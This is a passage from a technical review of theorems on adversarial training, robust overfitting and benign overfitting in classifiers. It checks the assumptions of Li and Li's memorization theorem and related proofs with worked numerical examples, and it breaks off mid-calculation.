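| Signal, after phase I | Attacked copies | 0.0000013 | 0.1 | 7.5 million steps |
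| Noise of one example | Attacked copies | 0.000057 | 0.0092 | 1.9 million steps |

### What decides the order

Dividing the two formulas gives

T1/T0 ≈ N·α³/(σ_p·√d)³ = N × (signal-to-noise ratio)³.

The learning rate and the starting scale σ_0 cancel. The factor N appears because all the examples share the signal, but each has its own noise. The ratio is cubed because the signal's wait depends on α³ and the noise's wait depends on the cube of the noise patch's length, with two factors of that length coming from the rate and one from the starting value.

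With the table's numbers, the signal-to-noise ratio is 10.8. Its cube is about 1,250, and multiplying by N gives a T1/T0 of about 25,000. Including λ multiplies this by (1 − λ)/λ, or one ninth, giving about 2,800, which agrees with the ratio of 1.9 million steps to 690. If the signal strength were only 0.2, the signal-to-noise ratio would be 0.22 and N times its cube would be 0.2, so the model would learn each example's noise before the signal.

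The same quantity determines the outcome of ordinary training. In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied a similar network trained on clean patch data with a single noise patch per input. They proved that when N times the q-th power of the signal-to-noise ratio is at least about 1, some filter learns the signal while the noise components stay near their starting size, and both training and test loss become small. When the condition fails, the network can still fit the training data, but its test loss stays above a constant.

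In ordinary training, learning the signal first is enough to prevent memorization. Every example's ψ falls once the network has learned the signal, so the gradient driving the noise components fades long before they could reach order 1. Adversarial training removes this protection, because the attacked copies still have a ψ of one half after the network has fit the clean copies. The ratio T1/T0 gives only the order in which the network learns signal and noise. Memorization depends on whether the attacked copies' ψ stays large during the long interval between T0 and T1.

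Without the clean copies (λ = 1), the network could learn w* only from the residual signal, whose signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.11. The cube of that ratio is 0.00125, so N times the cube is below 1 for any training set of fewer than about 800 examples. With 20 examples, the network would memorize every attacked copy before it learned much about w*. The theorem's guarantee of good clean accuracy in this regime therefore depends on the clean term in the loss.

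### The induction, and a limit on the number of examples

The three phases as told so far lean on each other. The signal recursion contains ψ_i, which depends on the noise components, and the noise recursion contains ψ′_i, which depends on the signal. Li and Li deal with this by assuming two bounds for all steps before some step T:

- every signal component is at most about 1/α,
- every noise component is at most about 1 in absolute value.

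Here "about" allows for powers of log d. Both bounds hold easily at the start, and while they hold, the two recursions nearly separate. V_i is of order 1, so it changes ψ_i by no more than a constant factor, and the signal can be analysed as though there were no noise. This step needs a true constant, because a margin that grew like a power of log d would change ψ by far more. The signal part of the attacked copies is of order ((α − δ)/α)³, about one millionth, so the noise can be analysed as though there were no signal. Li and Li derive the three phases under these assumptions, then show that both bounds still hold at step T, so the argument can move on to the next step.

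The difficult part is showing that the signal component is still at most about 1/α at step T. The attacked copies increase it slightly at every step, so the proof has to bound the sum of their ψ′ over all training steps. Li and Li state that this sum, averaged over the examples, is at most about 1/(η·σ_0). But each ψ′_i stays near one half until the network has learned example i's noise, which takes about T1 steps, and T1 contains a factor of N. The sum should therefore be about N/(η·σ_0), so the stated bound appears to be missing a factor of N.

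Jelassi and Li's version doesn't have this problem because they assume so few faint examples, on the order of log log d, that the factor cancels after averaging over all N examples. In Li and Li's setting, every training example has an attacked copy, so the factor doesn't cancel.

In the table of waits, the noise wait is about 95,000 steps per training example, while the wait for the signal to take off again doesn't depend on N. The signal wait is 7.5 million steps from u = 0.1, or a little over 3 million if we include the clean copies, which raise u to about 0.23 before their effect fades. With 20 examples, memorization comes first, at 1.9 million steps. With 100 examples it would take 9.5 million steps, and by then the residual signal would have raised the signal component to about 10. The signal alone would then give attacked copies a margin of order 1, so the network would withstand the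 signal-only attack and training would push it only weakly to memorize.

Working through the argument for general d shows that it holds when N is well below d^0.475, slightly less than the square root of the patch dimension. The assumption that N is some power of d therefore allows values of N that are too large. Fixing this would take a stated upper limit on N and a slightly more careful bound, and the three phases would still occur below that limit. The limit is very small compared with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, although the patch model is not meant to match real images quantitatively.

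The 2025 version also loosens the condition on signal strength, requiring only that α and σ_p be powers of d for which the clean signal-to-noise ratio grows with d. That makes T1/T0 large but doesn't guarantee the stall. If α were d^0.9, for example, the attack would leave a residual signal of about d^0.4, which is 40 at d = 10,000, while the noise patch has length 0.92. The network could then still learn the signal well from attacked copies. The narrower choice in the earlier section, α ≈ d^0.249, avoids this.

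Lee and Chung reach the same end state without relying on the signal being nearly completely removed from every example. In their theorem, the network first learns the feature of the ordinary examples, then memorizes noise in at least one of the examples whose feature it cannot learn.

### How the training loss reaches zero

Reaching a margin of order 1 on every example doesn't guarantee that the loss goes to zero. The loss isn't convex, so gradient descent could in principle converge to a point where the loss is positive. One such point is W = 0, where every response and the gradient are zero but the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Training starts close to this point, so each component grows slowly for a long time before it grows quickly.

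Li and Li rule out such resting places after T1 with a Łojasiewicz inequality, which says that the length of the gradient is at least some constant c times the loss:

‖∇L‖ ≥ c·L.

While the inequality holds, the gradient can vanish only if the loss does. It holds after T1 for two reasons. First, for positive margins the logistic loss and its slope ψ are nearly the same size. At a margin of 2, the loss is 0.127 and ψ is 0.119. Second, the gradient contains the squared responses u_r² and v_(i,j,r)², which are no longer tiny after T1. The gradient along w* is then at least proportional to the clean part of the loss, and the gradient along the noise patches is at least proportional to the attacked part. Before T1 the squared noise responses are around 0.0001, so the bound along the noise patches fails badly.

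For a small enough learning rate, each step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)·‖∇L‖². Combined with the inequality, this gives

L ← at most L − A·L², with A = η·c²/2,

which is the earlier recursion with the sign reversed, and the reciprocal again settles it. 1/L now rises by at least A per step, so t steps after T1 the loss is at most 1/(A·t). Suppose A = 0.01 and the loss starts at 0.5. It is below 0.01 after 9,800 steps, and the next factor of ten takes another 90,000.

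Li and Li give the rate as about 1/(η·t), leaving out constants and logarithms. A factor of N again seems to be missing, because each memorized example receives only 1/N of the gradient. A margin that grows at a rate of (η/N)·e^(−V) reaches about log(η·t/N), which corresponds to a loss of about N/(η·t). With this correction, training takes longer, but the loss still goes to zero.

The 1/t rate also helps the induction continue after T1. The sum of 1/t grows only logarithmically, so the steps from one million to ten million contribute about as much in total as the steps from ten million to a hundred million. The signal and noise components are therefore guaranteed to drift by at most logarithmic factors over any polynomial number of steps, though not over unlimited training.

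## What the learned weights imply for clean and robust error

Li and Li's main theorem (Theorem 5.9 in the 2025 version) describes the network after gradient descent has run for polynomially many steps in d. With high probability,

- U is of order α^(−q),
- V_i is of order 1 for every training example i.

They conclude from this that clean test error and robust training error are both o(1), meaning they shrink to zero as d grows, while robust test error is at least ½ − o(1). With two equally likely classes, an error of one half is no better than guessing.

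"Order 1" has to leave room for logarithmic factors, because the margins keep growing slowly while the training loss falls towards zero.

### Why memorized noise doesn't help on new inputs

Li and Li analyse new inputs by splitting each filter into two parts, w_r = u_r·w* + β_r, where β_r is perpendicular to w*. Noise patches have no component along w*, so a filter's response to them comes from β_r alone. By the end of training, β_r is the sum of what remains of the random starting weights and a multiple of each noise patch the filter has memorized.

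Suppose a filter responds to the noise patch of one training example with strength 1. A new noise patch is nearly perpendicular to it, so the memorized patch adds only about 1/√d = 0.01 to the filter's response to the new one, with a random sign. If the filter has memorized 20 examples, these contributions add up like the steps of a random walk, to about √20 × 0.01 = 0.045. The starting weights bring the total to about 0.046. After cubing, a new patch contributes only about 0.0001 to the margin, compared with 1 for a memorized patch.

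The table shows the margins for this filter at d = 10,000, with a signal component of 1/α and one noise patch per input. (Real training would spread the 20 examples over several filters.)

| Input | Signal part | Noise part | Share misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example, clean | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Training example, attacked | 0.000001 | 1 | 0% |
| New example, clean | 1 | about ±0.0001 | 0% |
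| New example, attacked | 0.000001 | about ±0.0001 | 41% |

### From margins to error rates

On a clean new input, the network makes a mistake only if the noise part falls below −1. In the example, that takes a response 22 standard deviations below zero, which never happens in practice. Li and Li reach the same conclusion through a bound from Jelassi and Li, who incorrectly treat the cube of a Gaussian variable as sub-Gaussian, meaning that its extreme values are no more common than a Gaussian's. A standard Gaussian exceeds 5 about three times in ten million draws, so its cube exceeds 125 as often, whereas a Gaussian with the same standard deviation as the cube (3.9) would practically never reach 125. With the correct tail, the exponent in the bound drops from about 1/σ_p⁶ to about 1/σ_p². Clean test error still goes to zero, but more slowly than in the paper.

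On an attacked training example, the memorized noise alone keeps the margin positive. We can confirm from the training loss L that the margin is positive, without estimating V_i. Each misclassified example has a loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69, and the attacked copies have weight λ in the loss, so the network misclassifies at most a fraction L/(0.69·λ) of them. For a loss of 0.01 and λ = 0.9, this bound is 1.6%, so with 20 examples the network misclassifies none of the attacked copies.

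An attacked new input has a weak signal and no memorized patch. The network misclassifies it when V is below −(α − δ)³U. V is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the error is half the probability that the noise term V is larger in magnitude than the signal term (α − δ)³U. The error approaches ½ as that probability approaches 1.

In the example, the noise part is typically a hundred times as large as the signal part, but the error is 41% rather than almost 50% because cubing exaggerates the difference. Before cubing, the response to the residual signal is 0.01 and the response to the noise is typically 0.046, so the network makes an error only when the noise response falls below −0.01, or 0.22 standard deviations below zero. Spreading the memory over ten filters, with two examples each, raises the error to about 49%, because the random responses of all ten can then outweigh the signal.

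The two small responses have a common origin. The attack leaves about 1/√d of the signal, and the network's memory of a training patch carries over to a new patch with a strength of about 1/√d. Robust test error therefore depends on factors that the proof mostly absorbs into its logarithmic terms.

That makes the proof's assumptions worth testing. The four checks below are calculated from the formulas in Li and Li's paper but do not appear there.

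### How much of the signal the attack must remove

In the last step of the proof, Li and Li take every β_r to have a length of order 1. The noise part on a new input is then about σ_p³ and the attacked signal part about (1 − δ/α)³, so the step works only if σ_p is larger than 1 − δ/α, a condition the paper does not list. With the narrower parameters at d = 10,000, σ_p is 0.0092 and 1 − δ/α is 0.01 before logarithmic factors make it smaller, so the step depends on those factors. The 2025 version also allows σ_p = d^(−0.9), which is 0.00025 at this d, so the step fails as written.

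A better estimate of the length of β_r removes the problem. A filter can respond with strength 1 to a patch of length σ_p√d only if β_r is at least 1/(σ_p√d) long. Its typical response to a new noise patch is σ_p times the length of β_r, so this response is at least 1/√d, whatever the value of σ_p. The step therefore requires 1 − δ/α to be smaller than 1/√d. The assumptions guarantee this, but only by a factor of polylog(d), since they set 1 − δ/α to 1/(√d·polylog(d)).

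The bound of ½ − o(1) still holds, but the o(1) term is larger than in the paper's last line, where it is exponentially small in d. For a single filter, the error falls short of ½ by about 0.4 times the ratio of the two responses, and this ratio shrinks only as an inverse power of log d.

The result also depends on the radius. The next table uses the same filter, with 20 memorized examples, and varies only how much of the signal the attacker leaves in new inputs.

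| Signal left after the attack | Robust test error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 1% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 49% |

An attacker who removes nine tenths of the signal hardly troubles this network. The theorem therefore covers only attacks that leave less than about 1/√d of the signal. (Training against a weaker attack would also change the filter, since the attacked examples would contain more signal to learn from.)

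### Whether robust test accuracy rises before it falls

Robust overfitting in the strict sense of Rice and colleagues requires robust test error to fall and then rise. The theorem describes only the end of training, so any period of lower robust test error would have to come earlier, most likely in the long interval between T0 and T1, when the network has learned the signal but has not yet memorized any noise.

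During that interval, a filter's response to a new noise patch still comes from the random starting weights and is about 0.0092 at d = 10,000. Its response to the residual signal is 1 − δ/α, or 0.01. The two are nearly equal, so the outcome again depends on the logarithmic factors.

The table gives the robust test error for one filter that starts with a positive signal component and ends up memorizing 20 examples. The middle column includes one factor of log d = 9.2 in both δ and σ_0. The last column uses smaller starting weights, σ_0 = d^(−0.7), and a radius with 1 − δ/α = d^(−0.6).

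| Stage of training | Logarithms ignored | One factor of log d in δ and σ_0 | Smaller starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 46% | 49.5% | 48% |
| Signal learned, nothing memorized | 14% | 49.5% | 0.3% |
| Examples memorized | 41% | 49.5% | 46% |

The first column shows a clear improvement followed by a decline. But Li and Li's assumptions include the logarithmic factors, which shrink the residual signal and enlarge the starting weights, and just one such factor in each removes the improvement. Greater width also weakens the improvement. The 2025 version lets the number of filters m grow in proportion to N. All of them respond to the noise in a new input, and the sum of their cubed responses grows like √m, while the residual signal stays the same size.

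Under the stated assumptions, robust test accuracy stays close to chance throughout training. The theorem proves a large robust generalization gap, but it does not reproduce the pattern on CIFAR-10, where robust test accuracy climbs far above chance before it drops.

The last column suggests that the model itself could produce the full curve. A peak requires the residual signal to be stronger than the response of the starting weights, and a decline requires it to be weaker than the response of the memorized weights. With the original parameters, these limits are about d^(−0.509) and d^(−0.5), so the range between them is very narrow. Smaller starting weights lower the first limit to about d^(−0.709), which puts a residual signal of d^(−0.6) well within the range.

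Memorization also seems to happen before the signal component can grow rapidly again. With 20 examples, η = 0.001 and λ = 0.9, memorization takes about 12 million steps, while the residual signal would need about 50 million to restart that rapid growth. These are estimates of typical sizes for one filter, and a proof would still have to control how the noise patches interfere with one another.

### What an unrestricted attacker can do

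Li and Li define robust error over all perturbations within the radius δ, but the training loss they drive to zero includes only the signal-only attack. Their lower bound on robust test error, ½ − o(1), still holds for the full ball because allowing more perturbations can only raise the error. For the same reason, their upper bound on robust training error may not hold for the full ball.

That bound fails badly for the filter with 20 memorized examples. Its β_r has length about 5, so moving a noise patch a distance t in the direction opposite to β_r lowers the response by about 5t. A clean training example has a response of 1 to the signal and 1 to the noise. An attacker can leave the signal unchanged and still change the predicted class by pushing the noise response below −1. This takes a change of length about 0.4, which is about 4% of the radius of 9.8.

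A clean new input has a noise response near zero, so a change of about 0.2 is enough to fool the network. An unrestricted attacker can therefore fool this network on every training example and every new example, so robust training and test error are both 100% and the robust generalization gap is zero.

Other parameter choices within the theorem's assumptions don't help. Replacing a noise patch with its negative works regardless of how the filters have stored the noise. The radius always allows this replacement, because the theorem requires a signal much longer than the noise patches and a radius almost equal to the signal strength.

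The gap in the theorem therefore holds only when the attacker can change nothing but the signal. Training against an unrestricted attacker would go differently, because memorizing noise would barely lower the attacked loss. The theorem doesn't cover that case.

In their proof, Lee and Chung also limit the training attack to the signal patch, but they measure robust test error against every perturbation within an ℓ∞ radius. Their test-time attacker uses the memorized direction to overpower the signal the network has learned. Memorization therefore damages robustness both by removing the pressure to learn more of the signal and by giving the attacker a new direction to exploit.

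### Training without clean examples

Standard PGD training sets λ = 1, so the loss contains no clean examples. With 20 training examples, memorization then happens before the network learns the signal. Memorization takes about 1.7 million steps, while learning the signal takes about 69 million. During memorization, a typical signal component grows by less than 3%.

Phase I then effectively disappears. The network still fits the attacked training examples and has a robust test error of about one half, but its clean accuracy depends on the random starting weights. In the one-filter example, the response to a clean signal has size about 0.1 and the filter's starting sign, and the response to new noise is about 0.046. The network misclassifies about 1% of clean new inputs if that sign is positive and about 98% if it is negative. With more filters, the outcome depends in the same way on the starting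 sign of U, so the theorem's claim about clean test error fails for roughly half of all starting weights.

A tiny share of clean loss is enough to prevent this. The network learns the signal first as long as (1 − λ)/λ is larger than 1/(N × (signal-to-noise ratio)³), which is about 1/25,000 here. With a clean-loss share of 0.01%, it would learn the signal in about 700,000 steps, still before it memorized the examples.

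With more training data, the network would also learn the signal first, but the gap would disappear. With far more than 800 examples, the signal component would grow to about 10 before the network memorized any noise, which is large enough for the network to classify new inputs correctly even when they are attacked.

With this radius and λ = 1, the network therefore either memorizes the examples before it learns the signal or learns the signal well enough to withstand the signal-only attack. Neither outcome matches the CIFAR-10 networks, which have good clean accuracy after training on attacked images alone. This is the most serious of the four problems with applying the theorem to standard adversarial training, because the clean accuracy that the theorem is meant to explain comes from the clean examples in the loss.

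A weaker attack avoids this difficulty. Lee and Chung train only on attacked examples, with an attack radius too small to erase the signal, and prove that the network still learns the signal. They also prove that if the network can represent the feature of every training example, its responses to noise stay at their starting scale and robust test error goes to zero.

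## Proofs in which fitting adversarial examples does little harm

In another group of proofs, adversarial training fits every training example, including mislabelled ones, yet robust test error still ends close to the lowest any classifier could reach. This is called benign overfitting.

Two of the proofs use data in which signal and noise overlap instead of occupying separate patches:

x = α·y·w* + ξ.

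Here w* and α are the signal direction and strength, as in the patch model, and ξ is noise with a standard deviation of about 1 in each of the d coordinates and along w*. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is therefore about α/√d. A share p of the labels is wrong in both the training and test data, so even a classifier that predicted every true label would have a measured error of p.

### Linear classifiers

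Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, trained a linear classifier θ·x by gradient descent from zero weights. For a linear classifier, the worst ℓ2 perturbation has a simple form. It moves the input a distance δ directly against θ, which lowers every margin by δ‖θ‖. A new input with a correct label has an average clean margin of α·‖θ‖·cos φ, where φ is the angle between θ and w*. Dividing by ‖θ‖ gives

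attacked margin = α·cos φ − δ, plus or minus about 1 from the noise.

The classifier resists the attack on nearly all new inputs when α·cos φ exceeds δ by a few units. The main step of the proof shows that α·cos φ is at least roughly α²/√d when δ is small. If α grows as a power of d with exponent between 1/4 and 1/2, robust test error approaches p. At d = 10,000, the signal strength α would be between 10 and 100. The result requires the radius to stay below a fixed constant and d to exceed N² by at least a logarithmic factor.

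The bound also contains an error term proportional to log N / log t, where t is the number of training steps. With N = 50 examples, this ratio is still 0.28 after a million steps, so the guarantee strictly applies only to extremely long training. The weights start at zero and grow without limit, while their direction converges.

Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, object that Chen and colleagues never show that robust training error is small, which benign overfitting requires. This gap looks fixable, because the direction of θ converges to the classifier with the largest attacked margin on the training set, and that margin is positive as long as δ is smaller than the data margin. After enough steps, the classifier should therefore label every attacked training example correctly.

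A more serious limitation is that ordinary and adversarial training converge to the same direction under ℓ2 attacks, as *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* points out. These attacks reduce every margin by the same δ‖θ‖, so they don't change which direction has the largest worst-case margin. The theorem describes data on which ordinary training would already produce a robust classifier, whereas ordinary training on photographs does not.

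### Two-layer networks with wrong labels

Wang and colleagues extended the result to two-layer networks with ReLU-like activations and fixed output weights. At every step after the first, they train on the worst perturbation anywhere in the ℓ2 ball, so their attacker is much stronger than the signal-only attack. They prove three things, with high probability, for long enough training:

- Robust training error is zero, even though a small share of the labels is wrong.
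- Clean test error is at most p plus a term that shrinks exponentially in N·α⁴/d. This holds for any radius up to α.
- Robust test error is also close to p, provided that δ/α is below a constant times √N·SNR.

They also prove that every classifier has robust test error of at least one half once δ reaches α, because the attacker can then move every input to the midpoint between the two classes.

The main step in the proof by Wang and colleagues is to show that no example's ψ ever exceeds another's by more than a constant factor. When d is much larger than N², the training inputs are almost perpendicular, so each example mostly raises its own margin. An example whose margin falls behind has a larger ψ, so it catches up. Suppose the factor is 3 and 10% of the labels are wrong. In the worst case, the wrong labels pull against the true signal with strength 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, while the correct ones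 pull towards it with strength 0.9. The signal component therefore keeps growing, even though the network also memorizes the wrong labels.

Several earlier proofs of convergence assumed the "lazy" regime, in which the weights barely move from their starting values. Wang and colleagues instead choose starting weights much smaller than the first step of gradient descent. The network classifies every training example correctly after that step, and the weights can then grow without limit. But the proof still relies on adversarial training following nearly the same path as ordinary training, so here too the attack changes little.

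### Vision transformers

A vision transformer splits an image into patches, called tokens, and uses attention to combine them into weighted averages, with weights computed from the tokens themselves. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified version with one attention layer and a fixed linear output. Each input has M tokens. The first is one of two perpendicular signal vectors of length α, depending on the class, and the rest are Gaussian noise perpendicular to both signals. All labels are correct. The attacker may move each token by up to δ.

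Their theorem distinguishes two ranges of the radius:

- **δ up to about α/log d_h**, where d_h is the width of the attention layer. Attention learns to concentrate on the signal token, and the theorem requires N·SNR² to be at least a constant. The proof shows that an attack of this size can change an attention weight by a factor of at most about 1.36.
- **δ from there up to a constant fraction of α.** The attack cancels the updates that would favour the signal token, so attention stays almost uniform and the transformer behaves like a linear model. The theorem then requires N·SNR² to be at least about 1/ε, where ε is the target training loss, and training takes M times as long.

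In both ranges the robust training loss falls to ε, and robust test error is at most exp(−C·d·SNR²·(1 − δ/α)²) for some constant C. The matrix that carries token content to the output starts small and must grow substantially for the loss to fall. The matrices that compute attention change appreciably only in the first range.

The second range is narrower than the formula suggests. The two signal vectors are 1.41α apart, so an attacker with a radius of 0.71α can move both to the same midpoint, and no classifier can have a robust error below one half. Zhang and colleagues prove a weaker limit, an error of at least 25% once δ reaches α. Uniform attention also dilutes the signal, since only one of the M tokens carries it while the attacker can move all of them. A network that averages its tokens can withstand a radius of only about α/(1.41·M), or 4% of the signal strength for 16 tokens. The formula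 doesn't show this dependence on M because the theorem treats M as a constant.

The result requires extremely high-dimensional data. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the dimension d must exceed N⁴/ε⁴, which is more than a billion for 20 examples and a target loss of 0.1. The result also falls outside the stricter definition of benign overfitting that Wang and colleagues use, because all the labels are correct and a perfect classifier therefore exists.

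### Deep networks and the choice among perfect fits

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, asked whether any networks that fit the training data perfectly are also robust. Their proof does not involve training, so it does not address whether gradient descent finds such networks or how far the weights move.

Their inputs lie in a cube with sides of length 1, and the attacker may change each coordinate by up to δ. The two classes are at least 2δ apart, and labels may be wrong at random as long as one label is clearly more likely at every point. The radius must be less than a sixth of the smallest distance between any two training inputs. Their network has the form

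f(X) = Σ_i y_i·Γ_i(X) + g(X)·(1 − Σ_i Γ_i(X)),

where Γ_i is 1 within δ of training input i and falls to 0 just outside, and g is a network that approximates the best possible classifier. It has the same structure as Li and Li's ball classifier, but with a robust g in place of the non-robust one.

The training loss depends only on what f does within δ of the training inputs, where g has no effect. Putting the non-robust classifier back in place of g therefore gives another global minimum, with high robust test error. Replacing g with a classifier that is always wrong gives a minimum that fails on almost every new input. Shi and colleagues prove only that minima with low robust test error exist, but their formula makes those with high error easy to construct too. Zero adversarial training loss therefore does not by itself determine robust test error.

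They also bound the harm from memorizing wrong labels. Each wrong label occupies a cube of width 2δ. The attacker can push any input within δ of that cube into it, so the vulnerable inputs fill a cube of width 4δ. The total volume at risk is at most N·(4δ)^d, and the extra robust error of the best minima is proportional to this.

Fitting adversarial examples can do noticeable harm in two dimensions. With 1,000 evenly spread training inputs and δ = 0.005, the vulnerable squares cover up to 40% of the area, so if a tenth of the labels are wrong, up to 4% of new inputs fall in the vulnerable square of a mislabeled example. With the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 and δ = 8/255, the volume of one vulnerable cube is about 10^(−2,769). If inputs are spread fairly evenly over the input cube, as the theorem assumes, stored labels alone therefore can't explain a robust test error of 50%. Photographs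 occupy only a tiny part of the input cube, so this conclusion may not apply to them.

The network also needs parameters to represent g, roughly ζ^(−d/s) of them beyond those that store the labels. Here s is the number of derivatives that the true label probabilities have, and ζ measures how far those probabilities stay from one half. For ζ = 0.1 and d = 3,072, this is 10 parameters if s = 3,072 but about 10^31 if s = 100. Slightly more parameters than examples are therefore enough only if the label probabilities are extremely smooth.

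### Proofs that adversarial training improves the features

Two further proofs are about what adversarial training adds to ordinary training, and neither relies on memorization.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's feature purification, adversarial training starts from a network that ordinary training has already fitted. Each input is a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and each filter in the network matches a useful feature but also contains a little of many others. Suppose a filter responds with strength 1 to its own feature and has weights of ±0.01 on 10,000 others. An input containing 20 of those others changes the response by only about 0.045, so clean accuracy barely drops. But the small weights together form a vector of length 1, and a perturbation of length 0.5 along it changes the response by 0.5. Adversarial training removes these small weights and leaves the useful part almost unchanged,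 so the network's weights stay close to where adversarial training started.

In Li and Li's patch model, by contrast, adversarial training creates a weakness of this kind by memorizing noise.

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* analyzes a network trained from small random weights. Robust features are strong but appear in only a few patches, while non-robust features are weak but appear in many. The network's response to a small input grows like the input's cube, so early in training the network learns each feature at a rate proportional to the sum of the feature's cubed strengths over all patches. Suppose the strong feature appears in one patch with strength 5 and the weak feature appears in 1,000 patches with strength 1. The sums are 125 and 1,000, so ordinary training learns mainly the weak feature. An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 1 can then cancel that feature in all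 1,000 patches at once.

When training includes this attack, the weak feature contributes nothing, while the strong one still contributes 4³ = 64. The network therefore learns the strong feature. The paper's attacker takes one gradient step against the current network, so the attack builds up as the network learns. Li and Li proved both this result and the memorization theorem. The two are compatible because this attacker's radius is far smaller than the strong feature, which leaves a robust way to fit the attacked examples.

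### What decides the outcome

The formula α·cos φ − δ shows how these quantities interact. From zero weights, the first unperturbed step of gradient descent moves a linear classifier in the direction Σ y_i·x_i, which is the sum of the training inputs multiplied by their labels. With correct labels, this sum has a length of N·α along w* and about √(N·d) in other directions, so

cos² φ = N·SNR² / (1 + N·SNR²).

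When N·SNR² is small, cos φ is about √N·SNR, so the condition α·cos φ > δ becomes roughly δ/α < √N·SNR. Up to a constant, this is the limit on the radius in Wang and colleagues' theorem. Later steps change the examples' relative influence by at most a constant factor.

The table shows the robust test error of this classifier for d = 10,000 and α = 10, using Gaussian noise and correct labels.

| Training examples | N·SNR² | No attack | δ = 2 | δ = 4 | δ = 8 |
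|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.01% | 4% | 99% |
| 200 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0.002% | 43% |
| Unlimited | – | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

With 50 examples, overfitting is benign at δ = 2 but very harmful at δ = 8. At δ = 8, the classifier still fits every attacked training example, because a training example's margin, divided by ‖θ‖, is about 17, of which 11.5 comes from its own noise. The classifier's clean test error is practically zero, but its robust test error is 99%. A classifier that had learned w* exactly would have a robust test error of 2%.

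Depending on the radius, the data in the benign theorems can therefore produce either benign fitting or the gap seen on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues prove perfect robust training accuracy and low clean error for radii up to α, but they prove low robust test error only for smaller radii and leave the range in between as an open problem. The calculation suggests that harmful memorization occurs in much of that range, though it is not a proof, since a trained network could differ from the simple sum.

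Memorization also works better for the network in this setting than in Li and Li's patch model. Each noise vector here has a length of about 100, too long for an attacker with a radius of 8 to replace, whereas in the patch model an unrestricted attacker can reverse the noise patch.

Wrong labels matter less than the radius. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the signal part of the sum is multiplied by 1 − 2p, so N·SNR² is multiplied by (1 − 2p)². With 50 examples and δ = 4, making 10% of the labels wrong raises the robust error, measured against the true labels, from 4% to 18%. At δ = 2, the error stays below 1%.

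### Where the proofs conflict

The table sets the conditions side by side, leaving out logarithmic factors.

| Proof | Radius and signal strength | Number of examples | Signal-to-noise ratio | Wrong labels | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization in the patch model | δ removes all but about 1/√d of the signal | Needs fewer than about √d | Grows with d before the attack, shrinks after it | None | About ½ or more |
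| Linear classifier | δ below a constant, α above d^(1/4) | Fewer than √d | Between d^(−1/4) and 1 | Small share | Close to p |
| Two-layer network | δ/α below a constant × √N·SNR | Fewer than √d | N·SNR² below a constant, N·α⁴/d large | Small share | Close to p |
| Vision transformer | δ/α below a constant | Fewer than d^(1/4) | N·SNR² above a constant | None | Close to 0 |
| Deep network, existence only | δ below a sixth of the smallest distance between inputs | Any number that allows this distance | Not defined | Allowed | Near the minimum for some perfect fits, high for others |
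| Strong and weak features | δ similar to the weak feature, far below the strong one | A power of d | Strong feature far above the noise | None | Lower than after ordinary training |

The table omits Lee and Chung's memorization theorem because the theorem's outcome depends on whether the network can represent every training example's feature, and no column records that.

Most of the proofs don't contradict one another, because they cover different radii. The memorization theorem requires an attacker that can remove almost the entire signal, while the benign theorems limit the attacker to a fraction of it. Extending the benign setting to the memorization theorem's radius would not make the comparison fair, because the noise in the benign setting has a component along w*. With α = 10 and δ = 9.9, even a classifier that used w* itself would misclassify 46% of attacked inputs there. The patch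 model has no noise along w*, so its high error comes from training.

The proofs disagree about what a high signal-to-noise ratio guarantees. In the patch model at d = 10,000 with 20 examples, N·SNR² is about 2,300, and a filter equal to the sum of the labelled patches would have a cos φ of 0.9998. The theorem's filter, which has memorized all 20 examples, has a cos φ of only about 0.02, because its signal component is 0.1 and its noise part has length 4.9. The signal component stalled early because, with the cubic activation, the attacked copies contribute almost no gradient along w*.

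The activation therefore accounts for part of the disagreement. A rough calculation for a linear network, trained on the same patch data with the same mixture of clean and attacked examples, gives a cos φ of about 0.5 once the network has fitted the attacked examples. The signal-only attack would then fool the network on almost no new inputs, compared with 41% for the cubic filter. But this calculation ignores logarithmic factors, and shrinking the residual signal by one factor of log d raises the linear network's error to about 44%.

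In regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a class, fitting noisy data appears to be harmful. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Hao and Zhang that linear and lazy-regime regression models that fit noisy data become overly sensitive to small input changes, which raises their error under attack. This doesn't directly contradict the classification results, because a classifier can be sensitive and still output the correct sign, whereas in regression every change in the output adds to the error.

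## Simulations on synthetic data

The theorems hold once d is large enough, but they don't specify how large d must be. For three of the proofs, networks were therefore also trained on data generated from the proof's own data model, with d between 100 and 1,024. These simulations can show that the theorems' conclusions already hold at small d, but not that photographs resemble the data model, because the simulated data match it by construction.

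| | Li and Li | Lee and Chung | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension of a patch, d | 100 | 100 | 1,024 |
| Patches per input | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Training examples, N | 20 | 200 | 2 to 22 |
| Signal strength, α | 10 | 5 | about 3 to 324 |
| Typical length of a noise patch | 10 | 4 | about 20 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 1 | 1.25 | 0.16 to 16 |
| Radius of the training attack | 10 | 0.5 | 5% of α, on every token |
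| Length of training | 100 steps | 4,000 steps | until the loss is below 0.01 |

### Signal and noise with 20 training examples

Li and Li used ten filters with the cubic activation, starting weights of size σ_0 = 0.01, a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.9. After 100 steps, the network classified every training example correctly, with or without an attack. On new examples, its accuracy was 98.5% without an attack and 17.5% with one.

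Their formulas for when the network learns the signal (T0) and memorizes the noise (T1) give, with constants dropped,

- T0 ≈ 1/(η·α³·σ_0) = 1/(0.1 × 1,000 × 0.01) = 1 step,
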